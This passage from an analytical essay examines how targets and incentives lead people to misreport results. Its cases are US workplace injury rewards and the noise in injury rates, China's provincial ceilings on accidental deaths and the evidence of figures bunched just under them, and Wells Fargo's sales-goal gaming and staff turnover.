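A survey of US manufacturers provides a good estimate of how many give staff a reason to falsify injury figures, though no survey has counted how many firms falsify them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed manufacturers with 11 or more employees in 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that 22% rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. Almost 70% punished unsafe acts, and 56% tested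 workers for drugs and alcohol after an incident.

GAO found only two studies of whether rewards reduced injury reporting, and neither detected an effect. Both were weak. One asked nurses in two states how often colleagues reported injuries, and the other covered only rewards for behaviour. Both relied on what workers believed about reporting, since researchers seldom get access to the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought that rewards for low injury rates did discourage reporting, especially when the injury was minor, the prize was large or a whole team could lose it. Edison's investigators had described a similar pattern. A separate study at a large retail chain found some evidence that drug testing after accidents discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries.

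The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, also gives employers an incentive to record fewer injuries. It uses their injury records to choose which sites to inspect, and it exempts some companies with good safety systems and low injury rates from routine inspections.

In 2016 OSHA adopted a rule against punishing workers who report injuries. *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the rule's preamble suggested safety incentive programmes were generally suspect because they gave workers a reason not to report injuries, or to press each other not to. OSHA (2018) reversed that position in a memo. An incentive programme now breaks the rule only if the employer uses it "to penalize an employee for reporting" an injury instead of to promote safety, as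 quoted in Safety News Alert's *Drug testing, safety incentives OK under OSHA recordkeeping regulation*. A compliance publisher was still reproducing the memo in May 2026. The test depends on the employer's motive, so it seems a poor fit for what happened at Edison, where a worker might hide a sprain to protect the crew's bonus without any threat from a manager.

### Noise in honest figures

Injury counts vary by chance even when nobody hides anything. A site that averages 5 injuries a year, occurring independently, will record between 1 and 10 in about 98% of years. If 40 such equally safe sites are ranked in a league table, there is roughly an 80% chance that the best will report one injury or none, and more than a 70% chance that the worst will report 10 or more. Head office would wrongly conclude that one was a model site and the other was dangerous. RSSB found no sign that Network Rail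 routinely checked whether changes in its accident rates were larger than chance would produce.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) used data from ten construction companies to examine the reliability of the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the standard American measure of workplace injuries. They calculated that if a company has 5 recordable injuries in a million hours of work, which is a TRIR of 1.0, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12. To report a TRIR of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

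Statistical models by Hallowell and colleagues attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in the companies' injury rates to chance, and a company's past rate helped predict its future rate only with at least 100 months of data. They concluded that a firm that uses the rate to judge performance is probably rewarding luck. This applies to comparisons between managers, projects or years, but they accept that the rate can help compare whole industries over long periods. Several of them had used the rate to measure safety in their earlier research.

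Random variation in injury counts also makes cheating more attractive. If the manager of the site with an expected 5 injuries a year gets a bonus for 4 or fewer, doing nothing will earn it in 44% of years. Making the site a fifth safer, so that the expected number falls to 4, raises the chance to 63%. Leaving the site as it is but hiding one injury whenever the count is 5 raises it to 62%. Hiding that injury therefore improves the manager's chance of a bonus almost as much as a real 20% improvement in safety, with far less effort. Auditors can't detect this from a single site's results, but across many sites they can look for a suspiciously large number of results just inside the limit.

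### Minor injuries and disasters

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates, according to GAO. An independent panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The panel also concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its American refineries.

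None of this proves that the bonuses contributed to the explosion. But a refinery reduces hand injuries with gloves, guard rails and tidy floors, while it prevents explosions through maintenance, instruments and plant design. A bonus for low injury rates rewards only precautions of the first kind, as in the invented factory with its untested boiler.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico owned by the drilling company Transocean, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The following spring Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, measured by its incident rates, and its executives received bonuses that depended partly on those rates. It could say this without falsifying anything because a recordable injury rate gives a death the same weight as a cut with four stitches. At a company with 150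 recordable injuries a year, 11 deaths would raise the rate by about 7%, and a modest fall in sprains would offset that increase.

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths at their ten companies. Deaths are so rare that a real but weak connection would be hard to detect, but the finding still leaves a company without good grounds for treating a low injury rate as protection against a disaster. Managers have often assumed instead that minor and fatal accidents share the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio, so that fewer cuts today mean fewer deaths later. This idea, known as Heinrich's triangle, dates from the mid-twentieth century or earlier.

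The ratio of minor to serious injuries may not be fixed, but the cases against Edison and Network Rail don't rest on an odd ratio alone. Edison's own site records contained hundreds of missing first-aid cases, and Network Rail's ratio recovered as soon as the company explained the rules again. An unusual ratio is a reason to check the records, but it is a poor basis for forecasting explosions.

### Whether rewards have made work safer

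Three of the six studies of safety incentive programmes that GAO reviewed found that injuries fell. None of the three measured under-reporting, and all three acknowledged that workers might be hiding injuries to keep their bonuses. Two combined rewards for low injury rates with rewards for safe behaviour, so their effects cannot be separated. The third, a 2002 study by Hinze, separated the two and found that injury rates were lower where firms rewarded safe behaviour, while rewards for low rates made no difference. This counts against the idea that rewards for low rates mainly suppressed reports, but it is also no evidence that they prevented accidents.

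An older scheme at two American open-pit mines came closer to dealing with the problem. Miners earned trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods, when they and their work group avoided lost-time injuries or when they made useful safety suggestions. They lost stamps if anyone in the group failed to report an accident or injury. The psychologists Fox, Hopkins and Anger reported in 1987 that injuries, days lost and accident costs all fell sharply and stayed low for years. The penalty gave miners a reason to report accidents, but only those that somebody was likely to discover.

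Even at Network Rail, some of the improvement was real. Managers told RSSB that the league table had led to more work being done on track closed to trains and had given supervisors backing to prioritise their site inspections. Both were among the precautions that earned points directly.

GAO found more evidence that a good safety culture helps than that any reward does. Safety culture includes such things as open discussion of hazards and serious training. Of 21 studies of it, 16 found benefits for safe behaviour, injury rates or reporting. Three of the four that looked at reporting found that workers were more likely to report injuries where the culture was good. Most of these studies also relied on surveys or workers' memories, but they suggest that an employer who persuades staff to speak up will probably see its recorded injury rate rise at first. Some contractors believed that Network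 Rail had suspended another contractor, Carillion, in 2006 partly because it reported its accidents honestly.

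## Passing targets down the ranks: China's limits on accidental deaths

At Edison and Network Rail, a few layers of managers separated head office from the people who got hurt. China's central government has to reach 31 provinces, with an average of ten or eleven cities in each province and eight or nine counties in each city. It does this through a cascade, in which the capital divides a national target into targets for the provinces, the provinces set targets for their cities, and the cities set targets for their counties. In 2004 China began using a cascade to reduce accidental deaths.

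### The death ceilings

Promotion for provincial and city officials used to depend largely on economic growth, and safety was a secondary concern, Fisman told the AEA. After a run of severe and well-publicised accidents, the central government ordered safety targets at every level. The goal for 2004 was to cut accidental deaths by 2.5%. Chan and Gao (2012) write in *Death versus GDP!* that the targets' main purpose was to get local officials to balance growth against social stability.

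Each province received a ceiling for its total accidental deaths and separate ceilings for categories such as coal mining, railways, fires and "severe" accidents, which killed three or more people. Fisman gave the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths. Its leaders' careers wouldn't suffer if 1,300 people died, but at 1,301 the leaders probably wouldn't be promoted. This is the same kind of threshold as the factory manager's £10,000 bonus. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily*, a national newspaper, published the figures alongside the ceilings.

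Provinces could decide how to get their cities to cooperate. In 2005 Guangdong became the first to adopt a "no safety, no promotion" rule, under which local officials could be promoted only if they kept accidental deaths within the limits the province had set for them. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had such a rule.

In 2004, the first year of the limits, China Daily (2005) reported 136,755 accidental deaths, a fall of only 0.23%, while the number of recorded accidents fell by 16%. Some of that 16% may have been misreporting, because a minor crash is much easier to leave out of the records than a death, but a real fall in minor accidents would look the same. Fisman and Wang collected the published figures and found that reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8% a year.

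### Too many results just under the limit

Fisman and Wang had no independent count of deaths to compare with the official one, so they divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling and looked at how the results were distributed. A result of 100% meant that reported deaths equalled the ceiling.

They used a test devised by the economist Justin McCrary, which relies on the role of luck. If officials can influence the number of deaths only roughly, some provinces will finish just under the ceiling and about as many will finish just over it. A histogram of the results should then have columns of similar height on either side of 100%. Here is an invented histogram of 48 results, with one square for each:

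| Reported deaths as a share of the ceiling | Results | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 94–96% | ■■■■■■■■■ | 9 |
| 96–98% | ■■■■■■■■■■■ | 11 |
| 98–100% | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | 16 |
| Just over 100% to 102% | ■■■ | 3 |
| 102–104% | ■■■■■ | 5 |
| 104–106% | ■■■■ | 4 |

The test fits one line to the columns below the limit and another to the columns above it, then extends both lines to the limit, at 100%. In this example, the line fitted below the limit predicts about 17 results there, and the line fitted above it predicts about 3. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

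For total deaths, Fisman and Wang found that the number of results dropped sharply just above the ceiling. The drop was more than four times its standard error (*z* = −4.23), which would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tries if there were no real break. They also found a statistically significant drop in every other category.

The drop was largely absent after three quarters of the year. Fisman and Wang compared deaths up to the end of September with the full year's ceiling and looked for a drop at 75%. Only coal mining had a significant one, and many provinces were already close to their annual coal ceiling by then. In the other categories, the drop appeared in the last three months, when officials could see how many more deaths the ceiling allowed.

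The timing alone doesn't prove that anyone changed the figures, because a real safety campaign every autumn would also affect only the last quarter. The precision is harder to explain by real effort. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 has recorded 975 deaths by September, and its officials make it just safe enough to expect 325 more. If the deaths occur independently, chance will still typically move the final total by about 18 in either direction. With real effort, the number of provinces reporting each total should therefore decline gradually around the ceiling, whereas an official who controls the record can stop the count at exactly 1,300. A province could also stay at its ceiling by closing its coal mines for the last week of December, but it can hardly prevent road deaths that way.

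The drop was smallest for severe accidents and fires. Fisman and Wang suggest that officials found these deaths harder to reclassify or conceal, although they cite a newspaper report of a coal company that tried to pressure victims' families into keeping quiet about a mine collapse. They also say officials may have had less control over such accidents. Small numbers of deaths probably don't fully explain the smaller drop, because fires killed about 43 people a year in an average province, while agricultural accidents killed only about 13 and had a larger drop.

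Fisman and Wang studied deaths because they expected the counts to be hard to manipulate. In the AEA interview, Fisman said they were claiming only that officials had found some way to adjust the numbers, not that deaths had gone unreported. If officials can do that with deaths, he argued, people should worry more about measures that are easier to manipulate.

### Eight days after a crash

Officials could adjust the numbers by using the definition of a road death. Deaths within seven days of a crash counted towards the road ceiling, while later ones counted as natural deaths. This created an incentive to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially when a province was near its ceiling at the end of the year, according to a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly* cited by Fisman and Wang. Some victims may have benefited if this meant better hospital care, but it did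 not make the roads safer.

Road deaths made up nearly 80% of the total, so the apparent success of the ceilings depends heavily on them. They are also the only category with a good outside check. Traffic police supplied the official figures, but the health ministry made its own estimates from death certificates completed by doctors, using a sample of about 10% of the population. Hu, Baker and Baker compared the two series for 2002 to 2007 in *Comparing road traffic mortality rates from police-reported data and death registration data*. The death rate fell by 27% in the police figures but rose by 8% in the death certificates, though that rise was small enough to be due to chance. For 2007 the police counted 81,649 road deaths, while the estimate from death certificates was 221,135.

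The seven-day rule explains little of that gap. In *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2016) multiplied the seven-day count by 1.08, a standard European ratio, to convert it to the usual thirty-day count. That would raise the police figure for 2007 to about 88,000 and leave some 133,000 deaths unexplained. The true ratio in China might be higher if officials or hospitals were deliberately pushing deaths past the seventh day, but it would have to be far higher to close the gap.

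Huang and colleagues also compared China with 13 other countries, where road deaths per head peaked at between 0.13 and 0.37 vehicles per person. In the police figures, China's peak came in 2002, at 0.06 vehicles per person. In the health ministry's figures, it came in 2012, at 0.17, within the other countries' range. This makes the police figures look doubtful, though the comparison assumes that China should follow a similar path.

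The death ceilings do not explain the whole discrepancy. The police figures began to fall in 2002, two years before the ceilings existed, and Chan and Gao say officials at first tended to leave road deaths out of the national targets, adding them in 2005. The gap did widen. The police rate was at most 62% of the rate from death certificates between 2002 and 2006, and 37% in 2007. But one year's figure from a sample is weak evidence of a trend, and *One outcome, many trends* (2016), a review of the sources on Chinese road deaths, warns that all of them have limitations. The comparison is still good reason to think that much of the reported fall in road deaths up to 2007 did not happen.

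The official figures for workplace deaths also look too low, although no comparable check exists for them. Fisman and Wang calculated that these figures implied 1.8 workplace deaths per 100,000 people in 2005, almost the same rate as in the United States. In the interview, Fisman put the real risk to Chinese workers at more than ten times the American level.

### When local officials' promotions depend on safety

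Because provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules at different times, Fisman and Wang could examine whether making local officials responsible had any further effect. They compared results before and after the rule in the 15 provinces that introduced one during the period. They allowed for differences between years, provinces and categories of accident, and for whether the province had met its economic growth target.

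Without the rule, provinces exceeded their ceilings 19% of the time. The rule was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points, or roughly half. The estimate is imprecise, and a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the rule had no effect. Fisman and Wang found no significant effect when they measured the death count relative to the ceiling instead of whether a province had exceeded it. Their abstract's claim of larger declines in accidental deaths is therefore stronger than these results justify.

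The fall in breaches could reflect real improvements in safety. A mayor whose promotion depends on safety has a reason to close a dangerous mine even if it provides jobs and tax revenue, and a distant governor may not know about the mine. Fisman and Wang's other explanation is that the rules made misreporting easier to coordinate. Local governments supplied the figures that provinces passed on. Before the rules, a mayor who hid deaths took a risk mainly for the governor's benefit. Once both their careers depended on the count, they each gained from keeping it low.

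One result seems to favour the second explanation. Among provinces that met their ceilings, reported deaths were distributed almost identically with and without the rule. The rule seems to have turned failures into passes without lowering reported deaths in provinces that would have passed anyway. If mayors had improved inspections everywhere, reported deaths should have fallen in those provinces too. But mayors might have made a real effort only when they were in danger of missing the target, and Fisman and Wang warn that the data are too noisy to distinguish a general fall in deaths from one near the ceiling. Provinces also chose when to adopt the rule, and some may have taken other steps to improve safety at the same time.

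Provinces that met their growth targets were also more likely to stay under their death ceilings, which is surprising because faster growth usually means more lorries on the road and more coal mining. These provinces may have had better governments, or officials who were good at hitting whatever number they were given. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found a similar break in reported growth. Cities just met or beat their targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

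Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out real improvements in safety. The many results at 90% to 100% of the ceiling could mean that provinces prevented the worst death tolls and then adjusted their reported counts by a few deaths. Manipulation alone could also explain these results, if officials expected a count slightly below the ceiling to draw less scrutiny than one right at it. Reliable figures on industrial output or safety spending might settle the question, but Fisman and Wang had neither.

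Other writers believe that some of the gains were real. Chan and Gao credit the ceilings with reducing work-related deaths, but also associate them with more dishonest reporting and fluctuations in very serious accidents. China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* (2021) calls China "undeniably a safer place to work" than it was ten years earlier, although official figures still showed about 75 work-related deaths a day in 2020. An independent labour group has little reason to flatter the government. But China also became richer and its economy changed over the same period, so even if the improvement was real, the ceilings may not have caused it.

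The central government may not have wanted to know how much of the fall was false. Fisman and Wang suggest that if its aim was to limit public dissent, falling death figures might have been enough, whatever was happening in the mines. Goodhart had warned of the same motive. In 2007 the safety regulator issued a note clarifying which deaths counted, including those at unlicensed firms, but the note had no legal force. That year the State Council, the country's highest administrative authority, also called for penalties for covering up accidents. Fisman and Wang found no record of investigations into manipulated death figures. The regulator stopped publishing the quarterly figures at the end of 2011, although the ceilings remained.

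### Next year's ceiling

If officials could hide deaths, it is unclear why so many stopped just below the ceiling instead of reporting far fewer. Hiding more deaths is presumably harder, and a suspiciously low total may attract an audit. Officials may also have wanted to avoid the ratchet effect, in which a good result this year leads to a tighter target next year.

Suppose a province has a ceiling of 1,000 deaths and only 900 people die. If the capital sets the next ceiling 2.5% below the reported figure, reporting 900 deaths would give the province a ceiling of about 877, while reporting 990 would give it 965. Inventing 90 deaths this year would therefore raise next year's ceiling by 88. Worse, officials could get the same benefit without lying by easing off on safety once they were sure of meeting the target.

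Fisman and Wang found that a province's ceiling could be predicted from the deaths it had reported the previous year. Once they accounted for those deaths, the previous year's ceiling added little to the prediction. They estimated that, other things being equal, a province that reported 10% fewer deaths in a category would receive a ceiling about 5.6% lower the next year. They found no sign that the central government set more lenient ceilings for provinces that had finished below their previous ones.

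Officials don't seem to have invented deaths to get a higher ceiling. If they had been padding their totals in good years, large falls in reported deaths should have become rarer once the ceilings began, but they were about as common after 2004 as before. Fisman and Wang could test this only for a category covering industry, commerce and non-coal mining, the only one with figures from before 2004. They also knew of no anecdotes about invented deaths, although they had several about hidden ones.

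This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against widespread padding. If workplaces were really becoming safer, large falls should have become more common, and padding could have cancelled out the increase. The test also doesn't show whether officials reduced their efforts. Research on companies has produced mixed results, some of which suggest that the ratchet effect may not exist in every setting. One possible explanation is that ambitious officials expect to move on, so if a very low death count gets them promoted, their successors inherit the tighter ceiling.

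### Adding a margin at every level

Targets can also get harder as they pass down the ranks. Suppose the central government asks for a 2.5% cut in deaths and each level below adds one percentage point to be safe. The province then commits to 3.5%, the city to 4.5% and the county to 5.5%. A county that had 200 deaths last year must have no more than 189 this year, although a 2.5% cut would have allowed 195.

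Each level has an honest reason for doing this, because the number of deaths varies by chance. To have a 95% chance of staying within a ceiling of 1,300 deaths, a province needs to be safe enough to expect only about 1,242, or 4.5% below the ceiling. A city with a ceiling of 130 needs to expect about 113, or 13% below it. Smaller units need proportionally larger margins. These figures assume that deaths occur independently, but a single mine explosion can kill dozens of people, so the true margins would be larger.

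Fisman and Wang had figures only for whole provinces, so they couldn't see whether death ceilings became tighter at lower levels of government. The best evidence comes from China's targets for economic growth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Target Setting in Tournaments*, found that provincial targets in the five-year plans from 1986 onwards were generally 10% to 30% higher than the central one. City targets from 2004 to 2015 were another 2 to 3 percentage points above those of their provinces. Some cities were therefore aiming for growth 4 to 6 points above the central target.

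Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of officials competing for promotion. Suppose *k* equally able mayors compete for one promotion that each values at *V*. Each has a 1/*k* chance of winning, so a mayor will accept effort that costs up to *V/k* and will give up if the governor demands more. The governor raises the pressure by setting a higher target, which in the model makes promotion depend more on results. If *e* is the percentage by which a mayor's score rises when results improve by 1%, the governor does best to choose a target at which

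*e* = 2*k*/(*k* − 1).

The value of *e* is 2.07 with 31 competitors, as among provincial leaders, and 2.22 with 10, as among the mayors of a typical province. Officials with fewer rivals have a better chance of winning and will put up with more pressure, so targets should rise at lower levels, where fewer officials compete. The model doesn't determine the size of the increase, which depends on how strongly the target affects promotion.

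Some of the evidence supports the model. Provinces with more cities set lower growth targets, as it predicts. The extra margins also shrank when growth began to matter less for promotion. In 2012 every province had a growth target above the central one, but by 2016 only 84% did. Between those years, President Xi Jinping said that growth would no longer dominate the evaluation of local leaders. Li and colleagues also considered whether local officials raised their targets to show loyalty or to win support from above, but found that neither explanation fitted all of the data.

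Higher growth targets affected what local governments did as well as what they reported. In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that regions falling short of their growth targets built more infrastructure, sold more land and took on more debt to close the gap. Local targets also rose quickly in booms and came down slowly afterwards, which added to the pressure. In another paper, Chen used other measures of output to check for false reporting and concluded that over 80% of the effect was real economic activity, though manipulation remained possible. By analogy, a county facing a 5.5% cut in deaths might do more for safety than one facing 2.5%. But a county can borrow to raise growth quickly, and it may have no equally quick way to make its roads safer.

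### False reports on the way back up

Local officials report deaths up through the same levels of government that pass the targets down. Fisman and Wang quote a Chinese adage in which a village lies to the town, the town lies to the county, and so on up to the central government. Suppose 1,000 people die in accidents and the counties leave 5% of the deaths out of their reports. The cities receive a figure of 950 and remove another 5%, and the provinces do the same. The central government receives a figure of 857, so the three omissions of 5% have together hidden about 14% of the deaths.

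Adding up the figures for the whole country doesn't correct this. Honest mistakes tend to cancel out, because some provinces count too many deaths and others too few, but officials who fear exceeding a ceiling all have reason to report too few.

The officials best placed to catch a false report have little reason to look for one. A city's safety bureau may know that a county has relabelled a death on a building site, but the county's deaths count towards the city's total, so correcting the report moves the city closer to its own ceiling. If the mayor's promotion depends on that ceiling, the correction also hurts the record of the bureau's own boss.

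The ratchet effect makes the underreporting grow each year. Suppose the county with 200 deaths never becomes safer but must report 5.5% fewer deaths each year than the year before. It hides 11 deaths in the first year and 49 in the fifth, when it can report only 151. An honest official who took over in the fifth year and reported all 200 would be about a third over the ceiling. Edison's managers faced the same problem.

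Such a system also gives the central government poor information about its own staff. In a study of how Chinese mayors enforced the one-child policy, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2019) found that mayors' reported results predicted their promotion, while a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. For some kinds of harm, the central government can bypass local officials, as it does with automatic pollution monitors that send it their readings directly. But somebody still has to classify a death on a building site, and in China that was usually a local official.

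## Promotion, dismissal and staff turnover

A Chinese governor whose province exceeded its ceiling on deaths risked losing a promotion to someone else. Over many such decisions, a target changes who works in an organisation as well as how they behave.

Managers may dismiss employees who miss a safety target and those they catch cheating to meet it. Some employees may resign because of the pressure, and managers may promote those with the best figures.

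### Who stays

Suppose a company has 100 factory managers who are all equally good at safety. Eighty of them report injuries honestly, and each has a 50% chance of meeting the year's target by luck. The other 20 are willing to hide injuries, which raises their chance to 90%.

If the company dismisses everyone who misses the target, it keeps 40 honest managers and 18 dishonest ones. The dishonest share rises from 20% to 31%, although nobody becomes less honest. If the company fills the vacancies with the original mix and does the same every year, the share reaches 42% after five years and eventually levels off at about 56%.

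Dismissing managers for cheating helps lower the share who are dishonest, but the company has to catch many of them. Each year, it would need to catch 44% of the dishonest managers who met the target to hold the dishonest share at 20%. If it caught only 10%, dishonest managers would still make up 29% of those left after the first round of dismissals.

The effect of resignations is harder to predict. If a quarter of the honest managers who met the target leave because they expect to fail next time, the dishonest share of those remaining rises to about 38%. But dishonest managers may also leave, either because lying is stressful or because they want to go before anyone checks the records. Resignations also make turnover statistics harder to interpret, because a manager who quits in November to avoid dismissal in January counts as a voluntary departure.

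Promotion can give dishonest managers power over others. If the company promotes at random from the managers who met the target, 31% of those promoted will be dishonest. If it promotes the managers with the lowest injury counts, the share could be much higher, because hiding injuries can lower a count further than luck usually does.

The example understates the benefit of targets because it assumes that all the managers are equally good. Their figures therefore differ only through luck and false reporting. In a real company, some of the managers who miss the target run dangerous factories, and dismissing them makes workers safer.

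### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, the bank in Holmström's example, dismissed thousands of employees for gaming its sales targets. Because the targets were not about safety, the case is evidence of how staff respond to pressure but not direct evidence about accidents. The bank's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were partly judging their own oversight, and put most of the blame on executives.

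Every year the Community Bank, which ran Wells Fargo's branches, set goals for selling more products, such as current accounts and credit cards. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because executives expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank passed the goals down to regions and then branches, and ranked employees against each other at every level. In Arizona, district managers phoned branches several times a day about sales. In Los Angeles, some district managers dressed in costumes and formed a gauntlet, which each manager had to run down to reach a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

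In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales goals. Witnesses said managers sometimes transferred or dismissed people for missing their goals, but the investigation didn't establish how many. According to two witnesses, the personnel department told managers in about 2013 or 2014 to stop dismissing people for this reason.

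The bank's internal investigators recorded 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Dismissals for gaming rose from 21 to a projected 223 over the same period. Part of the increase may have come from closer investigation, since the bank set up a task force on the problem in 2002 and began using audits to find suspicious activity.

In August 2004 one of the investigators wrote that staff felt they couldn't meet their goals without gaming, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs. The investigator recommended that the bank consider cutting or abolishing the goals and ending the threat of dismissal. Two other banks had sharply reduced such dismissals by changing their incentive schemes. The memo reached the chief auditor and several other managers, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

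Wells Fargo's Community Bank kept raising its sales goals until 2013. Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct. Many had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Others had signed up their own families, including a branch manager whose relatives held 81 accounts, 24 of them in a teenage daughter's name.

Regional leaders complained that each year's goals built on the previous year's sales, including the accounts nobody used. As at Edison, this ratchet effect made it harder for a manager to start being honest.

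### Gaming the check on quality

Wells Fargo also tried to measure whether customers wanted what they were sold by tracking the funding rate, the share of new accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. An empty account suggested that the customer had never wanted it. From 2010, district managers risked losing some of their bonus if their funding rate fell below 85%.

Some managers took the minimum share of new accounts that had to be funded as permission to leave the rest empty. By the time the minimum was 87.5%, which allowed one new account in eight to be empty, the head of the Arizona region was telling a district manager to stay above it but to remember "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

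Other employees faked the funding of new accounts. At one point a banker received credit for a new account only if it contained $100, so some bankers opened an account without the customer's permission and moved $100 into it from the customer's existing account. Others put in their own money and took it out again. The consultants PwC later identified 1,534,280 accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that employees might have opened without permission and funded in this way. Some may have been legitimate, because a customer who moved the minimum into a new savings account and then forgot about it could have left much the same record.

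Wells Fargo employees also gamed the bank's customer satisfaction survey. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought a case against several former Wells Fargo executives, and the judge's *Report and Recommendation* found that millions of accounts had false contact details, such as a Wells Fargo email address in place of the customer's own. Employees sometimes entered these to hide unauthorised accounts from customers, and sometimes to keep customers from receiving the survey. John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive, took the good survey results as a sign that the Community Bank was well run.

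Executives could still use the funding rate as a warning about quality after employees had gamed it. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. The directors' analysts found the same trends when they removed every suspicious account from the Los Angeles figures. But the executives chose to tolerate empty accounts because they feared that stricter rules would reduce good sales too.

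### Whether the goals drove people out

At least 30% of the Community Bank's employees left in every 12-month period from January 2011 to December 2015, and 41% left in the year to October 2012. It is tempting to blame the sales goals for this, but banks lose many junior staff anyway. An internal report compared annual turnover in 2010 with that of other financial companies:

| Job | Wells Fargo | Other financial companies |
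|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 33% | 28% |
| Personal bankers | 27% | 23% |
| Service managers | 10% | 8% |
| Branch managers | 11% | 10% |

Teller turnover at Wells Fargo was 33%, 5 percentage points higher than at the other companies. If the sales goals caused that difference, they account for about 15% of the tellers who left. That estimate could be too low, because the other companies may have had sales goals too and the figures come from before the peak in 2012. It could also be too high if Wells Fargo differed in other ways, such as paying less. The comparison came from Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the goals, who didn't name the other companies.

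Dismissals for cheating made up no more than about one in 30 departures. They removed about 1% of the workforce a year, while total turnover was at least 30%.

There is some evidence that the goals led staff to leave. The bank raised daily sales targets every January, a campaign the directors linked to higher turnover. In September 2012 a member of Raphaelson's own team wrote that overly aggressive goals were a significant cause of staff leaving. After the scandal, the bank set up a programme to rehire former employees, including people who had left because of sales pressure.

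None of this evidence measures how much of the turnover the goals caused, and turnover may also have contributed to the misconduct. Many branch employees were inexperienced, and witnesses said that inexperience and pressure together led employees to break the rules. The goals probably made turnover worse, but the 2010 comparison is weak evidence that they caused most of it.

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, seems not to have worried much about turnover. According to one witness, she thought there would always be people willing to work in the branches.

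### Fear of dismissal, and the 1%

The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs after an investigation. Most had admitted misconduct, and they often blamed sales pressure but rarely mentioned bonuses. Some may have thought that pressure was a better excuse than greed, and the lawyers didn't choose the records at random. But the investigator in 2004 had also concluded that pressure mattered more than bonuses, and a few hundred dollars a quarter is small compared with the loss of a job. Money wasn't the main pressure at Network Rail either. A company that abolishes a bonus but keeps the rankings and the threat of dismissal may therefore leave most of the incentive for gaming in place.

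The bank often promoted the employees who sold the most. Witnesses said that inexperienced bankers became inexperienced managers, who had learned that sales were what counted. Employees also took bad methods with them when they moved. One branch manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as though they came automatically with an account. The head of the Arizona region took it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. The bank had her teach her methods to other regions before the directors dismissed her in 2017.

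These accounts suggest that promotion helped gaming spread, though nobody compared the people Wells Fargo promoted with those it passed over. The investigations caught mostly junior staff. Only nine people above branch manager resigned or lost their jobs after an investigation between 2011 and 2015.

In November 2013, after a newspaper exposed some of the misconduct, Stumpf asked how many people the bank was dismissing for it and was told about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's workforce. He took this as good news because it seemed to mean that 99% of employees were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low.

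Wells Fargo's directors pointed out two mistakes in this reasoning. The 1% of employees dismissed each year for sales misconduct included only those the bank had caught. If it caught one cheat in ten each year, 10% of its employees were cheating. The 1% was also an annual figure, so at that rate an employee who stayed for five years had about a 5% chance of dismissal.

The number of dismissals also depended on how hard the bank looked for violations. In late 2013, senior executives were so worried about the number of dismissals that the Community Bank temporarily stopped actively searching for them while it tried to work out the cause. A fall in dismissals during that pause would not have been evidence of better behaviour.

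Wells Fargo's auditors misread the bank's dismissals for sales misconduct. In December 2013 they rated its process for detecting such misconduct "Effective", partly because the bank was finding offenders and dismissing them. But the bank replaced the dismissed staff with new employees, who faced much the same sales goals.

### Promoting mayors on figures they can change

Wells Fargo had no independent measure of how good its managers were, so we can't tell from its records whether sales figures picked out the best ones. In their study of the one-child policy, Suárez Serrato and colleagues had such a measure for 697 Chinese mayors who held office between 1985 and 2000. Provincial governments judged mayors partly on how far they held down population growth (births minus deaths per 1,000 people), and the mayors reported these figures themselves. The researchers later reconstructed the birth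 rates from census records, which provincial leaders could see only in census years. Local officials enforced the policy with heavy fines, sterilisation and coerced abortions, so a mayor who performed well by this measure may have done a great deal of harm.

Among mayors who reported meeting their target, a reported growth rate 1 per 1,000 lower was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of promotion that year, compared with an average chance of about 13%. Raising a city's economic output by 10% had roughly the same effect. The census figures had no such link, but the estimates are imprecise, and a difference as large as the one between the reported and census results would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

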